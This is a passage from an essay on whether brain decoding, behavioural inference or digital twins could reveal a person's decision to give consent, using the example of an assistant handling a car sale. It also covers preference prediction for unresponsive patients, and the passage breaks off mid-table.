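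The researchers also asked participants to think freely about things such as a favourite film quote or their morning routine. The decoder produced more words when participants thought about something verbal than when they tried to clear their minds. The output was mostly gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues did not print it, partly to protect the participants' privacy and partly because they could not tell whether it matched what anyone had thought. They state that they could not decode accurate, complete sentences from free thought.

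Better equipment may change this. Stanford Medicine (2025) expects implants that record from more neurons within a few years, and the researchers want to look beyond the motor cortex, at regions associated with language and hearing. But some of the difficulty may lie in the thoughts themselves, since, as Kunz and colleagues point out, many people's private monologue may not come in definite words. Ana could decide to let the car go while looking at a photo of it, without forming a sentence.

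### The motor-intent signal

If imagined speech looks like a faint copy of attempted speech, a device that decodes attempted speech might also print what a person is only thinking. Kunz and colleagues therefore looked for a difference between the two. They mixed attempted and imagined words at random within the same session because brain recordings drift over time, which could make any two sessions look different.

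The researchers found a consistent difference in average brain activity between attempted and imagined speech. They averaged the activity patterns over all seven words for each kind of speech and called the direction from one average to the other the "motor-intent" dimension. A recording's position along this dimension mostly shows whether the person was trying to speak, while the rest of the pattern shows which word it was. When the researchers removed this dimension from the data, the decoder still identified the words about equally well but more often confused trying with imagining. The signal was present even in T17, whose attempts to speak produce no visible movement.

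This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring whether a person intends to speak, but it falls well short of measuring whether she means what she says. An actor rehearsing the line "take the car, it's yours" and a woman reading the buyer's message aloud to her colleague both intend to speak, without meaning the words as their own.

The researchers used the difference between the two kinds of speech to train a decoder that stays silent during inner speech. They labelled recordings of attempted speech with the usual phonemes and recordings of imagined speech with "silence". The decoder remained about as good at attempted speech and mostly ignored the imagined kind, though they tested this only on stored recordings. (Why a decoder should ignore unintended speech in the first place is a matter for the section on mental privacy.)

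### The unlocking keyword

That solution doesn't work for people who want to communicate by imagining speech, because it makes the decoder ignore the signals they need it to decode. For them, Kunz and colleagues tried a password. T12 saw 40 sentences, each once with a star in front and once without. The star meant that she should first say "chitty chitty bang bang" in her head, a phrase that rarely occurs by accident. The system suppressed all output unless it detected the phrase.

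The keyword system behaved correctly in 79 of 80 trials (98.75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 93% to nearly 100%). A trial counted as a success if any words came out after the keyword, or if none came out without it, so the figure doesn't measure whether the words were right. The researchers had also set up the language model to treat sentences with and without the keyword as equally common. That was true in the test, but in daily life most of what passes through a person's head would come without the keyword. If the system unlocked by mistake for one in 80 of those sentences, it would do so ten times in every 800. The test involved one participant on one day, which is too little to show how often mistaken unlocking would happen in practice.

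The keyword also matters for consent. If Ana thought the keyword and then "yes, accept the offer", she would be addressing the assistant on purpose, which should satisfy Tadros and probably Manson. A decoder with a keyword would then give her a new way to say yes. It would not settle whether a decision she kept to herself counts as consent, because the system would be built to ignore such decisions.

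### Decoding without surgery

Few people would have electrodes implanted in their brains so that an assistant could handle tasks such as selling their car, but brain activity can also be measured from outside the head. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the tiny magnetic fields that brain activity produces, and electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity through the scalp.

*Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Neuroscience* in June 2026, describes a system called Brain2Qwerty. Participants typed sentences on a real keyboard while a scanner recorded their brain activity, and the system reconstructed what they had typed. According to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*, the study had 35 participants, and the system got 29% of the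 characters wrong with MEG and 65% with EEG. These are character error rates, so they cannot be compared with the word error rates from implants.

Such a system might learn from the rhythm of the keystrokes instead of from brain activity. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replaced the MEG recordings with artificial signals that kept only the arrangement of the time windows. Accuracy, averaged so that rare letters count as much as common ones, fell from 34.9% to 6.8%; chance would give 3.45%. So timing contributes a little, but most of the accuracy comes from the brain recordings.

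A newer version, described in the Meta preprint *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), does better. Nine people typed 22,000 sentences in total during ten hours of brain recording each. The average word error rate was 39%, and for the best participant, half of the sentences had at most one wrong word. Accuracy kept improving with more data. Part of the gain came from fine-tuning large language models, which also makes the system rely more on what people generally write.

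The numbers now overlap with those for imagined speech from implants, but Brain2Qwerty's participants were actually moving their fingers. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) lists other obstacles, including a room-sized scanner and an inability to work in real time. (Meta's abstract does mention "real-time" recordings, which may refer only to how the data were collected.) *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), which sets out a contest in decoding words without surgery, more bluntly criticises typing-based decoding for having no clear path to patients who cannot move their fingers. Implants do offer such a path. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) had two people with paralysis type by attempting finger movements, after as few as 30 sentences of calibration.

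The drawback of the typing studies for a consent reader is that by the time Ana is typing her answer, the assistant can read it on the screen.

Other non-surgical work decodes words that people read or hear. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) used recordings from 723 people who read or listened to five million words in total. Their system could decode even words that were missing from its training data, and it did better with reading than with listening. If Ana's brain activity were recorded while she read the offer, such a system might show that she had read the words "for parts". That would be useful evidence about whether she was informed, but not about what she decided.

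### Meaning instead of speech

Some decoders decode the meaning of a thought rather than the movements of speech. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* describes one that uses functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Participants imagined telling one of five short stories, and the researchers could identify the story from the decoder's output. When participants watched silent films, the decoder turned their brain activity into rough descriptions of the events.

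This sounds closer to a consent reader, since a person might make a decision before putting it into words. But Ienca reports a distinction by Narayan Sankaran and Winston Chiong that makes it less promising. Signals in the motor cortex are closely tied to a deliberate attempt to speak, while signals in the brain's network for meaning are active whether or not the person wants to communicate. They would be active if Ana were considering, remembering or worrying about a sale. So a device that decoded meaning instead of speech could pick up more of what is on her mind but lose the best evidence of what she is trying to do with it.

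Choosing between five known stories is also much easier than finding out what someone is thinking when it could be anything. An assistant that knew about an offer might have the easier task, since it would only have to choose between "accept", "decline" and "undecided". But knowing that someone is thinking about accepting does not show whether she has decided to accept.

### Neuralink's demonstrations

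Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has built the nearest thing to an assistant that acts on brain signals. In its VOICE trial, Kenneth Shock, who has ALS, received an implant in January 2026 and later spoke through a computer in a copy of his old voice. In training, Shock first said sentences aloud, then mouthed them silently and finally imagined them without moving, according to the Greek newspaper report *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (Τα Νέα, 2026). The French report *Je parle avec mon esprit !* (Clubic) put the delay at a few seconds and called the decoding imperfect.

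Later in the year, the company's engineers spent 72 hours at a participant's home and connected his implant to an agent based on Grok, xAI's AI model. GSMinfo's *Neuralink дозволила людині розмовляти телефоном силою думки* reports that he imagined the words "Hey Neuralink" and then a request, which the agent carried out on his computer. "Hey Neuralink" works much like the keyword in Kunz and colleagues' experiment, except that the decoded words now set off actions. A user can correct a wrong word on a screen, but an agent may act on the word before the user can correct it, for example by sending an email.

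According to Chip.pl's Polish report *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), the engineers also removed the physical button that participants had needed to start and stop the decoding, and the new software detects from brain activity when the person wants to speak. This is an improvement for people who are gradually losing control of their muscles. But pressing the button also clearly marked what followed as intended. Without it, the user depends on the software to distinguish an attempt to communicate from other brain activity.

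It is not known how well any of this works. Myle notes in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that the company had not published peer-reviewed accuracy data for Shock's demonstration. Chip.pl adds that only one participant tested the newer functions, and that Neuralink has released no detailed figures for their speed, accuracy or reliability. A video can show that the system worked once but not how often it fails, which would need to be known before an assistant with access to someone's property relied on it.

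### Signals that come before awareness

In most of these studies, people knew what they were trying to say or do. The *Nature* feature *Mind-reading devices can now predict preconscious thoughts* (Drew, 2025) describes an exception. Nancy Smith, who was paralysed from the neck down by a car crash in 2008, later had electrodes implanted in her posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain that helps plan movements, as part of a clinical trial. When she imagined playing an on-screen piano, she heard simple tunes, and it seemed to her as if the keys were pressing themselves. Richard Andersen, who led the trial, said the system detected her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously attempted it.

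This shows less than it may seem to, because Smith knew that she was playing the piano and what the tune was. Only the signal for each keystroke came before her sense of trying to make it. Her remark is also a description of how the experience felt, not a measurement of when she became aware of something. Still, the device acted before she felt that she had, and she did not recognise the action as her own.

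Neuroscientists have argued for decades about a similar signal, the readiness potential, a slow change in electrical activity that builds up over roughly the last second before a spontaneous movement. In the 1980s, Benjamin Libet found that it began several hundred milliseconds before people reported an urge to move. Some concluded that the decision to move is made in the brain before the person is aware of it. If so, a machine could act on the readiness potential without waiting for the person to become aware of the decision.

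Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, tested whether people can still cancel a movement once the readiness potential has started. Participants earned points by pressing a button with their foot while a light was green. They played against a computer that monitored their EEG and turned the light red when it detected a readiness potential. Pressing on red lost points, which gave participants an incentive to stop.

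Participants often managed to stop. They could cancel the movement if the red light came more than about 200 milliseconds before it began. If the light came later, they started to move even though they had seen it. The readiness potential therefore begins while the person can still cancel the movement.

One limit of the experiment is that participants stopped in response to a red light, which is not quite the same as changing their minds. When no movement followed the red light, it can also be hard to tell whether the participant had cancelled a movement or had never been about to make one.

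*An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) proposes that when people are free to move whenever they like, background activity in the brain drifts up and down, and a movement starts when it happens to cross a threshold. Researchers who look only at the moments before movements will always find a rise, known as the readiness potential, because they leave out the times when activity rose partway and sank again without a movement. On this account, the early part of the readiness potential is not a decision to move.

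The early signal also fails Renzo's test for reading, because it would look the same if the person cancelled the movement a moment later. A device that acts on it is predicting the movement, even if its electrodes record directly from the brain.

There is also a practical reason not to act so early. Preparing and carrying out a movement normally takes long enough for a person to stop. Ana's thumb might already be moving towards "accept" when she thinks of her father's things in the boot, and she can pull it back. A device that accepted the offer at the first sign of preparation would take that chance away. If the signal were then used as proof of what she wanted, she could only reply that she had not finished deciding.

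A fifth of a second hardly matters for a car sale, which people deliberate over for days, but an assistant could make the same mistake on a longer timescale. People lean one way and then the other as they deliberate, and an assistant that acted as soon as someone leaned towards a sale would turn a passing inclination into a sale. A delay would help only if Ana knew it was running.

### Has anyone decoded a decision to permit?

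Of the four states described at the start, researchers have clearly decoded only intention, and only in a narrow form. They can often tell which words a person is trying to say or which finger she is trying to move. These are intentions about the next few seconds. No study described here could detect that Ana intends to advertise her car next month.

There is some evidence that brain scans can detect something about people's desires, or at least how much they value things. Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues (2011), in *Choice from non-choice*, scanned people while they only looked at various goods, and the brain responses predicted better than chance which of two goods they would choose later. As Renzo's first device was meant to show, even perfect knowledge of someone's desires would give no one permission to do anything.

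A considered preference is harder to detect than a desire because it may not correspond to anything happening in the brain at the time. Someone who has not yet thought about whether to keep the car has no conclusion for a scanner to detect, even if she would prefer to keep it after thinking it over. A brain recording could at most help predict that preference.

There seems to be no published attempt to decode the decision to permit. The closest results are in decoding imagined sentences, which a person can use to say yes. The device decodes her words, and other people infer her decision from them, as they would if she had spoken. The same is true of the answers that some apparently unresponsive patients have given through brain signals, which a later section covers. Renzo's lamp is supposed to respond to the waiver itself, with or without words.

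In an experiment on this, participants could own small things they had won earlier in the session, and another person could ask to use them. The researchers would need cases in which the owner agrees reluctantly, and cases in which she would be happy to agree but refuses on principle. Otherwise the decoder might learn to detect pleasure. They would also have to wait until she had decided before telling her whether to answer by speaking or by pressing a key, so that the decoder could not succeed by detecting preparations to say "yes". Kunz and colleagues tried single arrows and drawings of lines for the same reason.

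Labelling the training data would be the hardest part. In the inner-speech experiments, the label was the sentence on the screen. That method can't provide reliable labels for permission, because a participant who gives permission because she was instructed to may only be playing along. If the researchers instead rely on what owners say afterwards, the decoder is trained on decisions that people went on to announce, whereas a consent reader is meant to detect decisions they haven't announced. Someone could ask Ana after the meeting whether she had already given up her claim when she put the phone away, or had only planned to say yes later. She may well not know, in which case the recording can't be labelled.

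## Inferring wishes from behaviour and records

Without electrodes, Ana's assistant can still infer what she wants from her messages, her purchases, the pages she opens and the offers she leaves unanswered. People mostly choose what they prefer, so a choice is evidence of the preference that would explain it. If Ana walks past a cheap bakery every morning to reach a more expensive one, she probably prefers the bread there, although she may just like the walk.

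Computer scientists call the automated inference of a person's wishes from their behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program gets a reward function, which scores each thing it might do, and learns behaviour that scores well. The inverse version starts from a person's behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it.

### The noisy-choice formula

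A program that took every choice for the person's best option would mistake slips for wishes. Someone who presses the wrong button in a lift has no wish to visit the fourth floor. The standard remedy is to assume that people lean towards the options they value more, without always choosing the best one:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × utility of the action)

Utility is a number for how much the person values the action and its results. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The program calculates the right-hand side for every available action and scales the values so they add up to 1. The number β describes how closely the person's choices follow her preferences. If β is 0, she picks at random, so the program can't learn anything about her preferences from her choices. With two options whose utilities differ by 1, she picks the better one 73% of the time if β is 1, and 95% of the time if β is 3.

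In the formula, only β multiplied by the difference in utility affects the choice, so a strong preference followed carelessly looks the same as a weak one followed carefully.

It also treats errors as random, whereas many human errors are systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that repeated errors distort the inference. A man who forgets every month to cancel his gym membership will seem to value the gym.

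### Three visits to a price page

Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.3 that Ana wants to sell her father's car. Then she opens a page that lists prices for used cars. She would do that with probability 0.6 if she wanted to sell and 0.3 if she didn't, since people look up prices for other reasons too. (All these numbers are invented.) Of 100 owners in her position, 30 want to sell, and 18 of those open the page. Of the 70 who don't want to sell, 21 open it. So 18 of the 39 visitors want to sell:

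(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.39 ≈ 0.46

The visit is real evidence, but it is still slightly more likely that Ana does not want to sell.

The result depends heavily on β. If the assistant doubled β, assuming that Ana's choices followed her preferences twice as closely, and kept the utilities the same, the noisy-choice formula would change 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.69 and 0.16. The same visit would then raise the probability to 0.66, so the assistant could go from doubting that she wants to sell to thinking it likely without learning anything new about her.

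Now suppose she opens the page three times. If the assistant treats the visits as independent, it compares 0.3 × 0.6³ with 0.7 × 0.3³ and gets a probability of about 0.77.

That step is valid only if each visit is a separate choice. Perhaps Ana's insurer has sent her a form that asks what the car is worth. She looks up the price, forgets it and looks again, then returns a third time because the form also asks for the price of a car with lower mileage. Once she had started the form, she would have made the second and third visits whether or not she wanted to sell, so they aren't further evidence that she does, and an assistant that didn't know about the form should stay at 0.46. If it finds the form in her inbox, the form explains the first visit too, and the probability should drop back to about 0.3.

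Personal records are full of this kind of repetition. One purchase can leave a receipt, a card payment and a delivery notice, and an assistant that counts them separately will become more confident without learning anything new. The records may also reflect the assistant's own influence. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the sales that people like the products. If the assistant had sent Ana an alert about rising car prices, her visits to the page might only show that she reads its alerts.

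Even if the figure of 0.77 were correct, it would be the probability that Ana wants to sell the car, and she can want to sell it without having allowed anyone to do so. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper on assistants that act unprompted, treats the user's condition as something an assistant can only estimate and must keep open to correction. A later section covers how sure the assistant should be before it acts.

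### Preferences and mistakes

The problem with the price page was too little information, so more data might fix it. A harder problem would remain even if the assistant had watched Ana all her life.

Suppose two buyers made offers for the car last year and Ana answered neither. Perhaps she wanted to keep the car, so ignoring the offers was no mistake. Or perhaps she wanted to sell it but has a habit of procrastinating, and because she found the subject painful, she put off replying until it was too late. If three more offers lapse, both explanations become a little more extreme, but the new evidence doesn't favour either one.

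Armstrong and Mindermann show how general this is. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a possible planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour anyway. This is true even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation doesn't help. An assistant could predict everything Ana does and still be wrong about what she wants.

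The obvious reply is that scientists face this sort of thing all the time and choose the simplest explanation. Most of the paper argues that simplicity will not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and some of the shortest ones turn out to be absurd:

- The person wants nothing at all and just behaves as she does.
- She wants exactly what she does at every moment and never makes a mistake.
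- She wants the opposite of everything she does and fails every time.

Any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour also has an equally simple counterpart with all the preferences reversed. Sensible explanations are long because they have to specify which errors people make and how large those errors are. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full explanation of a shopper's behaviour would have to include how strong that effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

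The one-line proof is beyond dispute, but it allows planners that nobody would take seriously. The argument about simplicity is less secure, because it depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language and because Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex. This makes little difference for Ana's car, since "she wants to keep it" and "she wants to sell it but procrastinates" are both sensible and about equally simple.

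### What could settle it

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not get from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" because they include a view about what counts as acting rationally. The noisy-choice formula is one such assumption, but it is too crude. Other researchers have built particular biases into their models, such as overvaluing the near future, and estimated these together with the person's preferences. An assistant might assume that people rarely want to pay late fees, or that a choice someone regrets the next day was probably a mistake.

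Assumptions like these make the inference possible, but whoever writes them into the software partly decides what it will conclude Ana wants. Views about what is rational differ between cultures, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. If the developers think that keeping an old car for sentimental reasons is a mistake, their assistant will often conclude that people who keep such cars really want to sell them.

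The assistant can also ask Ana whether she meant to let those offers go. Strictly speaking, her answer is more behaviour, so the one-line proof applies to it as well as to her clicks. Inferring her wishes from the answer requires assuming that she is usually sincere and roughly knows her own mind. That assumption seems much easier to accept than the others, but it sometimes fails. The section on conflicts between a reading and a person's word covers those cases.

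An AI could also look at how a person reaches a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice at a poker table with a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is improbable, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These preferences are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether it had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

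If Alice is human, brain recordings might take the place of the code. But brain signals lack the helpful names that variables in a program have, so the difficulty of labelling them returns. Even with a program, one has to trust that the names mean what they seem to mean.

### Guessing at motives

Some developers rely on a language model's general sense of how people work instead of explicit assumptions. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for the motives behind what people do on their computers. One model turns screenshots into plain observations, for example that a user asked a chatbot to make her text more theoretical and then complained that the result was pretentious. A second model groups the observations from one day and proposes a motive that would explain each group. It then repeats this process with the proposed motives from different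 days, looking for those that recur.

One observation can belong to several groups, which shows how ambiguous it is. A user's time spent on administrative chores suggests that she tends to take on too much if the system combines it with her volunteering for extra duties, but it suggests procrastination if the system combines it with a pile of unfinished urgent work.

In a first test, nine people let the system record their screens for at least four days. They then gave 174 ratings of statements about themselves, on a scale from −3 to +3. Half of the statements came from the new system and half from an earlier one that mostly reports facts, such as which timer app somebody uses. Participants found the new system's statements about motives far more revealing (1.17 against −0.37) and somewhat less accurate (1.30 against 1.72). The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but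 a test with nine people could easily miss a real difference.

In a second test, 12 other people rated 140 actions that an AI agent proposed to take for them. Actions based on inferred motives scored 4.60 out of 7 for meeting the person's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for actions based only on details of the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

One participant in that group thought a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion about him or her. Reactions like this are hard to weigh because people readily accept general descriptions of their character as accurate, a tendency psychologists call the Barnum effect. Zhao and colleagues compared the statements with plainer ones about the same person, not with statements about somebody else. They also did not check whether the motives predicted participants' later choices.

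The errors they report are easier to interpret. The system inferred that one man's cooking with friends competed harmfully with his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was bad, so the mistake was in the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say cannot come from observation. The system's description of another participant didn't fit her because it had observed her only during spring break. An assistant that had observed Ana during the week of her father's funeral might get a similarly skewed idea of how she feels about his car.

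### Digital twins

Researchers can test inferences about individuals more strictly by having a program answer questions as a particular person would and comparing its answers with hers. They call such a program a digital twin, and usually make one by putting what they know about the person into a large language model's prompt and instructing the model to reply as that person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every digital twin as a "lossy representation", since no set of inputs captures somebody completely.

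*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a large data set for this purpose. In early 2025, 2,058 Americans each spent about two and a half hours answering 500 questions on their personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. To test the twins' predictions, the researchers set aside the answers to 16 classic experiments on judgement and to a study in which people said whether they would buy 40 products at given prices. Participants answered the same questions again at least two weeks after the first round began, and their two sets of answers agreed 81.7% on average. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the twins' predictions reached 71.7%, or about 88% of the participants' agreement with themselves.

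The figure of 88% is hard to judge without knowing how well a program would do if it knew nothing about the person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the people from the Twin-2K-500 data set to 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job. They scored each twin by how close its answers were to the person's. If a person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answered 6, the twin scored 0.83. On average, twins given the person's full set of answers scored 0.748, and twins given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and religion, scored 0.746, so more than 480 further answers made almost no difference to this score. The main tests used GPT-4.1, and other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do much better.

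*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is more encouraging. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions, and they also filled in surveys. The current version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5 to create AI twins that predict each person's exact answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

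| What the program had to go on | Park and colleagues: survey answers matched | Peng and colleagues: average closeness (maximum 1) | Peng and colleagues: correlation between twins and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; random answers | 35% | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about this person | 59.3% (most common answer in the sample) | 0.734 (the language model alone) | 0.08 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.746 | 0.15 |
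| Detailed answers, plus an interview in Park's study | 72.8% | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | – | – |

In Park and colleagues' test, detailed knowledge closed about two thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. The two teams used different measures and mostly different models, so the columns are not directly comparable. They also asked different kinds of questions. Survey answers about politics or religion are related to one another, and the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten, even after the researchers had removed survey questions that closely matched the interview. Peng and colleagues deliberately included new situations that might have little to do with what the twins had learned.

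This probably explains much of the gap, and the economic games in Park and colleagues' study are further evidence for it. Participants played five games for real money, for example deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fully informed twins' predictions were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28, and participants who played again two weeks later differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. So in the part of the test most like a decision about property, two hours of interview and a long survey gave no better predictions than the average choice did. One reason was that the twins played too rationally.

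Several of the researchers have a financial interest in the subject, including three who co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people. The study's design and data collection predate the company. If anything, that financial interest makes the poor result on the games more credible.

Researchers built all these twins from data they had collected for that purpose. Ana's assistant would have receipts, messages and browsing history instead. *Synthetic Personalities* notes the lack of published twins made from data that firms already hold, such as loyalty-card records, so we can infer little from the accuracy figures about what could be done with ordinary records.

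### Right about the group, wrong about Ana

A program can be accurate about a population without data on the individuals in it. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system that got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time with no interviews or individual records. Errors about individuals also tend to cancel out in an average. If a twin overstates one owner's willingness to sell and another understates a second owner's, the predicted share of sellers can still be right.

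Suppose 90 of 100 car owners would accept a generous offer and ten would refuse. A program that predicts "accept" for everybody is 90% accurate, but it is wrong about all ten who would refuse, who most need somebody to notice what they want. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested whether models can fill in personality questionnaires for particular people, warns for the same reason that a low average error does not prove that a model can predict individuals' answers. Many of the models it tested gave answers close to those of people in general.

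Correlation is a better test because it shows whether a program can tell people apart, but it does not guarantee the right answer for any of them. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins given only demographics might predict 3 for both. Twins given more information might predict 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still one point off for each. Similarly, an assistant could know that Ana is more attached to her possessions than her neighbour is without knowing whether she would take the money.

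The twins in Peng and colleagues' study also resembled each other too much. Their answers varied less than people's answers did for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to those of the language model alone than to those of the person they were imitating. Park and colleagues found the reverse for their fully informed twins. In a check on 200 participants, these matched the person 73% of the time and the generic model 64% of the time. Newer twins therefore do seem to pick up something individual, at least about attitudes. To learn how they cope with unusual choices, researchers would have to score them separately on the answers that a person's background made unlikely. (The next section turns to predictors of this kind in medicine, where the patient may be unable to correct them.)

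Comparing a program's accuracy with people's own consistency can mislead too. Suppose someone would say yes to a request on 80% of days and no on the rest. If a researcher asks her on two random days, her answers will match 68% of the time. A program that always predicted yes would be right 80% of the time, more often than her own answers match, but it would be wrong on every day when she would have said no.

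A twin of Ana built last week would have this weakness during her meeting. It would give the same answer whether she decided to sell or keep the car when she looked at her phone, so by the test described at the start it is predicting her decision, not reading it. Some behaviour comes closer to a reading. If she had typed "yes, sell it" and then deleted the words, the draft would have reflected what she was thinking at that moment, and she would have typed something else if she had been leaning the other way. But the assistant would still have to work out whether she deleted it because she changed her mind, because her colleague was looking, or for some other reason.

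## Predicting the wishes of people who cannot be asked

Ana can correct her assistant's mistakes about the car after her meeting, but a patient with a severe brain injury often can't correct anyone, and the decision may be whether to keep the patient alive. A few such patients have answered questions through their brain activity. For the others, someone has to work out what they would have chosen.

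### Answering by imagining tennis

In 2006, the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a woman in a vegetative state, meaning she was awake at times but showed no outward sign of awareness. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through her home. In healthy people, imagining tennis activates an area that helps plan movements, while imagining walking through one's home activates areas used for navigation. Her brain activity looked like that of healthy volunteers. According to *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients*, this approach gave the first reliable evidence that some people with her diagnosis are conscious.

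Four years later, Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues used the two tasks to let patients answer yes or no. A patient heard a question and imagined tennis for yes or his home for no, for about half a minute at a time with rests in between. Of 54 patients with severe brain injuries, five could produce the right brain activity on request, and one used this method to answer questions about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. He answered five of six correctly, and the sixth produced no usable signal.

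A much larger study, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, tested 353 adults at six centres with fMRI, EEG or both. It tested only whether patients could follow commands, which is easier than answering questions. Of the 241 who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) responded in their brain activity. The centres did not choose patients at random, so the share among all unresponsive patients could differ. Thirty-six of those 60 had both tests, compared with only about a third of all participants, so a hospital that uses a single method probably misses some patients.

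These methods often miss patients who can respond. The other 112 patients could visibly follow commands at the bedside, but the tests detected a response in only 43 of them (38%). The lack of a detected response is therefore weak evidence that a patient is unaware, and no evidence that she is refusing something.

A patient who correctly answers a question about his father's name shows that he understood the question, remembered the answer and kept up the right kind of mental imagery long enough to give it. To consent to an operation, he would also have to understand what the doctors propose and, on most accounts in medical ethics, weigh it against the alternatives. Someone with severe memory loss may know his father's name but forget within minutes that anyone mentioned an operation.

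A patient who can answer only by imagining tennis or his home is also limited to questions that other people think of. Vincent, who agreed to "a needle" while picturing a thin one, could at least have asked how thick it was. The patient can't ask, and nobody would learn from his "yes" that he was picturing the wrong needle.

Doctors could reduce these problems by asking about the treatment itself. "Will you be able to breathe without the machine afterwards?" has a correct answer, so it tests whether the patient has understood the explanation. They could also ask for the decision in opposite forms ("Do you want the operation?", "Do you want us to leave it?"), which would reveal a patient who drifts into imagining tennis whatever he hears. Repeating a question helps too. If a scan shows the intended answer 90% of the time, the majority of three scans will be right 97% of the time if the errors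 are independent. They may not be, because a patient too drowsy to follow the first question may be too drowsy for all three.

If a patient did pass such tests, his "yes" would not raise the problem of unexpressed decisions, because he would be using an agreed code to tell somebody something through the scanner. That would count as communication under nearly every account of consent described earlier.

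### How well relatives guess

Doctors ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, to decide for most unresponsive patients. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* sets out two standards that surrogates can follow. Under substituted judgment, they choose what the patient would have chosen if able to decide. Under the best-interests standard, they choose what is best for her overall well-being.

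Under substituted judgment, relatives predict what a patient would want, and researchers have tested how accurate those predictions are. Nobody can check a guess against the wishes of an unconscious patient, so the tests use people who can still answer. In one scenario, the participant imagines that she has had a major stroke and is in a coma from which she probably won't wake. She says whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops, and her surrogate separately guesses her answer.

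In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) report the results of their 2006 review of 16 such studies, which covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates guessed correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than the next of kin whom the law would have appointed, and doctors did worse than either. Surprisingly, talking about treatment beforehand did not help. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review in which the median agreement was 71%, includes a 1994 study that linked such discussions with a 29% increase in accuracy.

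These percentages make surrogates look better than they are whenever most patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs answered questions about treatment for a stroke. The table compares the surrogates with a rule that predicts the majority's answer for every patient (calculated here from the study's counts).

| Choice offered to the patient | Surrogates correct | Majority rule correct | Patients in the minority whom surrogates identified |
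|---|---|---|---|
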